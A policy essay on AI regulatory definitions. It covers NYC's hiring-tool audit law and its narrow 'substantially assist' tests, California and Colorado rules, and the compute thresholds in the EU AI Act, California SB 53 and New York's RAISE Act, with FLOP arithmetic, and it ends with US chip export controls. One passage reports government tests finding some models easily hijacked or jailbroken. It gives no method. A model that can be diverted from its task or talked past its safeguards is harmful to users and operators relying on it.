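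"Data analytics" could describe almost any office software, and the council exempted some of the obvious cases by name, including calculators, spreadsheets and junk email filters (Gibson Dunn, 2023). Whether the law covers other tools depends largely on the word "substantially".

The department defined the phrase in April 2023, after two earlier drafts of its rules. An employer uses a tool to substantially assist or replace a decision only if it does one of the following:

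1. relies solely on the output, with no other factors;
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

In ordinary English, a score that counts for a third of a decision assists it substantially, but under the second test it must count for more than any other criterion. An employer that weights a score and an interview equally does not meet that test, even though the score counts for half the decision. When the rules came out, Gibson Dunn observed that they appeared to let employers use these tools without an audit outside the three listed cases.

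The same rules widened the list of techniques. Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that an earlier draft covered only tools whose developers refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and that the department dropped this condition. More kinds of software can therefore qualify, but only if employers use them in one of three ways. The definition drifted through official interpretation while the council's wording stayed the same. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

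### A recruiter who can overrule the score

Suppose an insurer in Manhattan receives 400 applications for claims adjuster jobs. It leases a machine learning tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the score beside the application and gives her own marks, also out of 100, for experience and for written answers. Company policy weights experience at 40%, written answers at 35% and the tool's score at 25%. The recruiter may advance a low scorer or reject a high one.

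The company's lawyer goes through the tests:

- **Sole reliance:** no, because the recruiter considers two other criteria.
- **Greatest weight:** no, because 25% is less than 40%.
- **Overruling a person:** no, because the recruiter can overrule the score and the score can't overrule her.

The lawyer concludes that the company owes neither an audit nor a notice. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips reads the law the same way. It writes in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers whose human managers play the predominant role "can properly note" that the law doesn't cover them.

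But a weight on paper can understate a score's influence. Take two of the applicants:

| | Experience (40%) | Written answers (35%) | Tool's score (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 80 | 75 | 30 | 65.75 |
| Second applicant | 75 | 75 | 90 | 78.75 |

The first applicant has more experience and equally good answers but finishes 13 points behind, because the extra experience adds 2 points and the tool's lower score takes away 15. If the recruiter gives most qualified people similar marks while the tool's scores vary widely, those scores will mostly determine the ranking. The rules refer to the weight of each criterion but don't require the employer to measure how much it affects the ranking.

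The recruiter may also sort the list by score and stop after 60 files. Nobody reads the other 340 applications, so the tool has in effect rejected those people, which looks like sole reliance. The company could reply that its policy allowed her to open any file. To settle this, the department would have to interview the recruiter or examine her records, and it has little reason to investigate because the company has filed nothing.

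Wright and colleagues point out that a job seeker could encounter the same vendor's tool at two employers but be protected by an audit at only one. The vendor would know about both customers but doesn't have to report who uses its tool, because the law places its duties on employers. It does so partly because the city has no power over developers based elsewhere.

### The search for posted audits

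For *Null Compliance*, 155 students from a Cornell University lecture course searched for audits and notices as a job applicant would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the findings, and the non-profit Consumer Reports emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

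Across the whole sample, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice, but only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its use falls outside the law. It may have emailed the notice to applicants or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of the law or because it is withholding an audit. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 14 posted audits could mean full compliance if only 14 of the 267 employers used tools in a way that required an audit, but compliance could be as low as 10% if 140 did.

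The replies to the emails show how employers used their discretion. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The students also found an employer that had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they had found in a pilot study that looked for posted audits. The 5% rate is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how common audits were among employers of this type.

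Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, and by early November 2024, after hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report, while more than 98% used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap shows how little of the market the public can examine, but it doesn't measure violations, because much of that software may only store and sort applications. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers had erased earlier figures by posting a new audit at the same web address.

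The published results are also surprisingly good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios and found only nine below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor audit, because a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a larger discrimination case.

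### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Staff on the city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so the complaints never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

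A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years and 12 test calls to the hotline. Twelve calls are a small test, but nine failures are enough to show that the hotline didn't work reliably. The failures also make the low number of complaints poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants also rely mainly on the employer's notice to learn that a tool has scored them, and an employer sends one only if it accepts that the law applies.

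The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and public posting. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. The comparison therefore covers only employers that had already treated the law as applying to them, and doesn't show how many others had wrongly decided they were exempt.

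The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood it to give the department no such power.

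The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, had made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The extra staff will help the department find defective audits, but to catch an employer that has posted nothing, it needs evidence of how the employer's recruiters use a tool's score.

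State legislators have proposed bills that would remove the exemption for tools that don't play the predominant role. Fisher Phillips notes that the bills would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its definition of "automated decisionmaking technology" while writing its rules. The November 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a manager used as a key factor. The version adopted in July 2025 covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the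 authority to change the decision.

New York's test depends on how much weight the score carries, while California's depends on what the reviewer knows and does. If the insurer raised the weight of its tool to 60%, it would need an audit in New York, but the tool would remain outside California's definition as long as the recruiter properly reviewed each case.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act, which had not yet taken effect, and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The 2024 act covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. The new law applies to "automated decision-making technology", defined as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an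 individual. Dropping "AI" from the scope is consistent with Schuett's advice.

Colorado's new AI law covers technology that has a "material influence" on a decision, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Ranking, scoring or recommending people counts if the effect is more than trivial. In August the attorney general's office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for "more than trivial". People who receive an unfavourable decision will be entitled to an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review.

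| | Earlier wording | Later wording | Recruiter reads every file and gives the score 25% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace" (statute) | Three tests of weight (rules) | Not covered |
| California | "Substantially facilitate" (2024 draft) | "Substantially replace" (2025 rules) | Not covered if she understands the score and can change the outcome |
| Colorado | "Substantial factor" (2024 act) | "Materially influence" (2026 act) | Probably covered, depending on the threshold |

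Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April over the 2024 act.

### Whether to narrow the definition

Cost is the main reason to narrow the law's definition. A yearly independent audit is a large expense for a firm that fills only a few posts, and a broad reading of the New York statute could require one for software that only tags résumés by keyword. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, makes a similar complaint about Colorado. He objects that the state has not estimated publicly what its rules would cost businesses, and he wants it to narrow the circumstances in which it presumes that a tool has material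 influence. He also asks for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final.

Narrow tests also save the regulator time. The New York department missed most potential problems at 32 companies, so it could hardly have handled audits from several thousand. An employer can apply the three tests without an engineer, because it knows its own hiring procedure better than it knows the software.

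However, the weight an employer gives a tool is a poor guide to whether the tool is trivial. An employer that hires typists solely on a machine-learning typing score needs an audit, while one that has a frontier model assess every applicant's character and intelligence can avoid an audit by giving the result a third of the weight. Under the tests, an employer can also leave the law's scope by rewriting its hiring policy without changing how its recruiters work.

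Critics add that the narrowing defeats the purpose of a transparency law. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who wrote a book on hiring algorithms, told the human resources association SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless". She was not surprised that there were so few audits, given how much discretion employers have.

Much of this disagreement is about audits, which are expensive. A declaration would cost far less. The city could keep its three tests for deciding who needs an audit but require every employer with a scoring tool to name the tool, state how much weight it carries and explain any exemption. The EU already requires something similar of providers who say that a system on its high-risk list poses no significant risk. Researchers could use the declarations to count the employers with scoring tools, a total they now lack, and inspectors could check a random sample of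 employers to see whether their recruiters followed the stated policy.

### When a recruiter uses a chatbot

An employer that has never bought a hiring tool can still screen applications with an LLM. Suppose a recruiter at a small firm pastes 40 applications into a general chatbot, asks for the ten best and reads only those. The LLM is a product of machine learning, and its list is a recommendation. The recruiter ruled out the other 30 applicants using only that list, so the first New York test applies and the firm should have had an audit before the recruiter used the chatbot.

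The firm would struggle to comply even if it knew this. An audit needs selection rates by sex and race, which the recruiter's chat history doesn't contain. The chatbot might return a different ten if she asked again, and its developer might replace the model before the auditor arrived. Her managers may not know she used it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them, but perhaps nobody at this firm has considered the question.

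The law may not apply if she uses the chatbot slightly differently. If she reads all 40 applications and treats the chatbot's list as a second opinion, her use of it meets none of the tests. If she asks for a summary of each application, the firm can argue that there is no "simplified output". The department's rules exclude software that only translates or transcribes text, and a summary falls somewhere between a transcript and a score. But a summary that calls one applicant "outstanding" and another "adequate" may influence her as much as scores of nine and six would.

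If she read only the ten applications the chatbot picked, no human would be involved in deciding on the other 30. California's rules would then apply, provided the firm was large enough for the state's privacy law to cover it. They would not apply if she read all 40 properly. In Colorado, the ranking would probably count as material influence whether she read ten or all 40, but the law excludes certain natural-language tools, and an employer could argue that a general chatbot is one of them.

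None of these definitions depends on how capable the model is. If the insurer replaced its scoring tool with a frontier model and kept the weight at 25%, New York's law would still not require an audit. The recruiter would probably trust the new scores more and overrule them less often, which would give the tool more influence over hiring without changing its legal status.

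## Compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York

Hiring laws apply regardless of how capable a model is, and Article 3(1) of the AI Act puts frontier models and spam filters in the same category. Lawmakers worried about the most capable models wanted a narrower category. Their concerns included expert help with a biological weapon and cyberattacks that an AI carries out without human direction. California's law on these models addresses incidents that kill or injure around 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

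Researchers first described frontier models by what they could do. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors that defined them as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The 2023 definition works only once there is a model to test, so the EU, California and New York base their thresholds mainly on training computation.

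### Estimating a model's training computation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for LLMs that use all their parameters for every piece of text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model runs forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

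- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Some models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters to process each token. The formula counts only these active parameters, because the others add no computation for that token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its total would be 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the dense version's total and slightly less than the 70-billion-parameter model's.

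| Model | Training FLOP | Over 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Over 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Over 10²⁶ (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| 400 billion parameters | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, all active | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |

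Developers can also calculate the number of operations from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds each runs, its peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. In one of the European Commission's examples, an H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or about three months on 25,000 chips.

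The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin matters near a threshold, because a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could actually have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't lower its total by training with less precise arithmetic.

### The EU's two lines

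The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission decided that it could not list those tasks, so its guidelines use an indicative criterion. A model is probably general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission had originally suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

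A model's abilities override the criterion. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech exceeds the threshold but is too narrow to be general-purpose, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models.

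The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as having systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

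A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. Regulators can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training, which the AI Act's definition of an AI system does not enable them to do.

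A provider can contest the classification by showing, for example with benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it thinks the risks remain and the provider must keep managing them. It also says that the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" can change. The 400-billion-parameter model might have been among the most advanced in 2023 but could have a good case for leaving the category in 2027.

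The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The additional duties begin when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The sparse trillion-parameter model would be an obvious candidate if it performed as well as the dense one, but someone would have to notice it first, because its developer has no duty to notify the Commission.

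The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### From a 2023 US order to California's SB 53

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report training runs above that threshold and the results of their safety tests. No model on the market had crossed the threshold at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The first to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The figure remained in other rules, including an export rule on model weights, the file of trained parameters that makes up a model.

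California adopted a compute threshold in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the act defines a frontier model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

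The legal meaning of "frontier model" does not depend on test results, so it is narrower than the ordinary meaning in some ways and wider in others. Grok 3 will still be a frontier model in California in 2035, when far smaller models will probably outperform it. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model there, even if it performs better than Grok 3.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The law requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage the risks, but it does not set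 safety standards.

The revenue test spares small laboratories paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing could train the most capable model yet and have only the lighter duties. It would move up a tier only in the year after its sales passed $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

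### New York's rewrite

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million on computing overall, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under that test, the start-up with no sales would have been a large developer.

The first version also had a separate rule for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. According to JD Supra, the rule covered them if their computing cost more than $5 million. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per H100 chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold.

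Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced both spending tests in New York's RAISE Act with California's $500 million revenue test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that they also removed distilled models, but considers that both states' laws still cover the most advanced developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a law with matching definitions, and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress also uses them.

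A shared threshold makes compliance simpler because a company needs to do the calculation only once for all these American laws. It also means that a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations falls outside all of them. If New York had kept its rule on distilled models, at least one state would have been collecting information about them, and other legislatures could have seen whether that information was useful.

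### Training that comes later

After a model's first long training run, developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to particular tasks, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers. The computation used for both counts towards the threshold in California and New York, according to Orrick's summary of SB 53 and Davis Polk's summary of the RAISE Act. A model released after 9 × 10²⁵ operations of training therefore becomes a frontier model if it then receives another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

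The EU's count is broader because the European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100, unless the answers are publicly accessible. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which are separate programs that score answers during reinforcement learning.

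Under the Commission's rule, another firm that does the later training takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

If the modifying firm can't find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the threshold is therefore less than a third as high for a firm that doesn't know the original figure as for one that does. Providers of the original models can spare their customers this lower threshold by publishing the figure.

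New York's law does not apply to companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It is less clear whether a small company is covered if it downloads and fine-tunes a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The American definitions count the original training run as well as the changes, and they have no one-third test. Read literally, they could make the company a frontier developer even though it did almost none of the training. But a court might well decide that the company had not "trained" a frontier model in the ordinary sense of the word.

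### How many models cross each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, as Rijo reports. The earliest was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said only a few models were above 10²⁶ FLOP, including models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other large laboratories to follow soon.

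Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, the California and New York threshold will cover about as many models in 2027 as the EU's did in mid-2025, and the number will then double about every 13 months. The Center for Data Innovation objects that lawmakers meant the threshold to cover only a handful of systems. It worries that developers will have to pay for audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk.

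Whether that objection holds depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, which SB 53 defines by deaths and dollar losses, the list should grow, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when 200 others can do the same. The state will then need more staff to read the reports. But if the purpose is to watch the few models whose abilities nobody yet understands, reviewing a model that 200 others match is a poor use of an inspector's time. The EU's definition, which refers to "the most advanced models", fits this second purpose better.

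There are also fewer companies involved than models. The 33 models averaged nearly three per developer. At that ratio, 200 models would come from around 70 developers, and those with less than $500 million in revenue would have the lighter duties in California and New York.

### The same capability for less computation

More models are crossing the thresholds, but developers are also learning to achieve the same results with less computation. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ in December 2026, which is still above the EU's threshold but far below California's. After about four and a half years, the number of operations needed would have fallen tenfold, to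 10²⁵.

The 16-month figure is a historical average, and progress on a particular skill can be much faster or slower. Developers of the best models generally use efficiency gains to improve their next model, so those models tend to stay above 10²⁶. But because of definitional drift, the fixed line increasingly misses models that are a few years behind the best but as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2023.

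DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an early example of how models below a compute threshold can still pose risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025 fell below California's threshold. But tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found them far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking, in which an outsider diverts an AI agent from its task, and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. The tests show that models with similar uses can differ greatly in risk for reasons that a count of operations doesn't capture. They don't prove that computation is a bad measure of capability, because they measured weak safeguards rather than superior ability.

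### Distillation

Distillation further weakens the link between computation and capability. Suppose a developer uses the trillion-parameter dense model to generate 2 trillion tokens of text, then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six.

- Training the small model: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
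- Writing the text: 2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The European Commission excludes the computation that trained the parent model, so the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the large model don't count toward the small model's total. That total is about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the amount that would trigger the EU's presumption.

The total also depends on details that have little to do with the finished model. If the developer discarded two of every three texts, it would also have to count the computation used to produce them, and the total would rise to about 1.3 × 10²⁵, over the threshold. If the text were publicly accessible, the computation used to produce it wouldn't count, and the total would be only 8.4 × 10²³. The small model would be far below California's threshold in all three cases.

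The small model won't match the larger one at everything, but the Center for Data Innovation points out that such models inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. It also lists other ways to derive a cheaper model, such as pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. The EU can partly address this by designating models below the compute threshold. It also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A provider that distils its own frontier model might therefore have to include the smaller one in its risk assessment. The American laws have no such mechanism.

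### Computation at the time of use

A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more of these steps often improves its results on hard problems. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 7 × 10¹⁵, a hundred times as many. These operations don't count towards any of the thresholds, because they happen after training.

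The laws do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so they measure part of the investment. But after release, a customer can buy more ability by paying for longer reasoning or for several copies that check each other's work. The developer can't know during training how much its customers will spend, so a threshold that included computation at the time of use would lose its main practical advantage, that a developer can apply it in advance.

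### The case for counting FLOPs

The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure at present. It combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number, which developers can estimate without much difficulty and need anyway to plan a training run. A regulator can check that number against how many chips were used and how many hours they ran, which are harder to misrepresent than the reasons an employer gives for a layoff or the weight a recruiter gives to a score.

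Small firms benefit most from this simplicity. At $2 per chip-hour, a firm with a computing budget of $50,000 can afford about 4.4 × 10²² operations, so it knows without any testing that a model it trains from scratch will fall below even the EU's lowest threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would cost about $112 million, which no company would spend by accident, and a company with that budget can also afford to write a safety report.

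The same arithmetic helps explain a dispute over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, which would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $11 million, which many start-ups could raise. Sacks is right that the threshold would cover smaller companies as chips became cheaper, but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, since most software companies don't train large models from scratch.

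Computation works best as a first filter that decides which developers have to do the expensive tests. The EU uses it in roughly this way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations gets extra scrutiny, but its provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. In California and New York, the threshold alone determines whether a model is a frontier model. A developer can't rebut the classification with test results, and no official can designate a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the 10²⁶ threshold. The American approach is more predictable for companies, but any mistake in the threshold remains until the law changes.

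The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have Congress direct CAISI to develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. One US threshold already relies on classified cyber tests. But a regulator that wanted notice of a large training run would still need a compute threshold or something like it.

### Changing the number

The three jurisdictions can change their compute thresholds at very different speeds. The European Commission can change the 10²³ criterion by revising its guidelines. It can change the 10²⁵ threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by delegated act. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. In October 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵.

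Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions still fit the technology. The department can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. If the department recommended a lower threshold in early 2027 and a new law took effect in January 2029, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by nearly two thirds in between, at the Reason Foundation's rate. New York's threshold is also set in statute, so if California changed its threshold first, the two laws would differ until New York's legislature acted.

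The department will also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Efficiency gains and distillation are reasons to lower it, because capable models are starting to fall below it, but the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. No single number can solve both problems, so a reform would have to add something like a capability test or a power to designate individual models.

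*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, offers guidance on implementing SB 53. It builds on the approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that informed the law. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

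However, the law's evidence is mostly about models above the threshold. Frontier developers publish reports on their frontier models, but nobody has to publish one on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Department of Technology could learn from the reports that some models above the threshold are harmless, but it would need outside tests, like CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, to learn that some models below it are dangerous. If it relied on the reports alone, it would be more likely to find reasons to raise the threshold than to lower it.

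California may soon give the compute threshold a smaller role. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies". If legislators adopted that scope, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would at most determine which companies had additional duties, and the state would first have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

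## US export controls, from chips to weights to named models

California, New York and the EU require reports from the developers of large models, while US export controls can stop a developer or chip maker from supplying a foreign customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and anyone sending a listed item to a restricted destination has to apply for a licence.

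The Bureau of Industry and Security began its AI controls with chips in October 2022, added model weights in January 2025, and restricted two Anthropic models by name in June 2026. Its stated aim has hardly changed over that time. In a revised chip rule a year after the first controls, the bureau explained that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

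### Measuring a chip

The regulations identify AI chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, as they do in estimates of training computation. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out that advantage. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is almost the same either way:

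- 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 2022 rule used the same calculation, though the name came later. It required a licence to send a chip to China if the result was 4,800 or more and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Connection speed matters for training because thousands of chips share the work and constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s.

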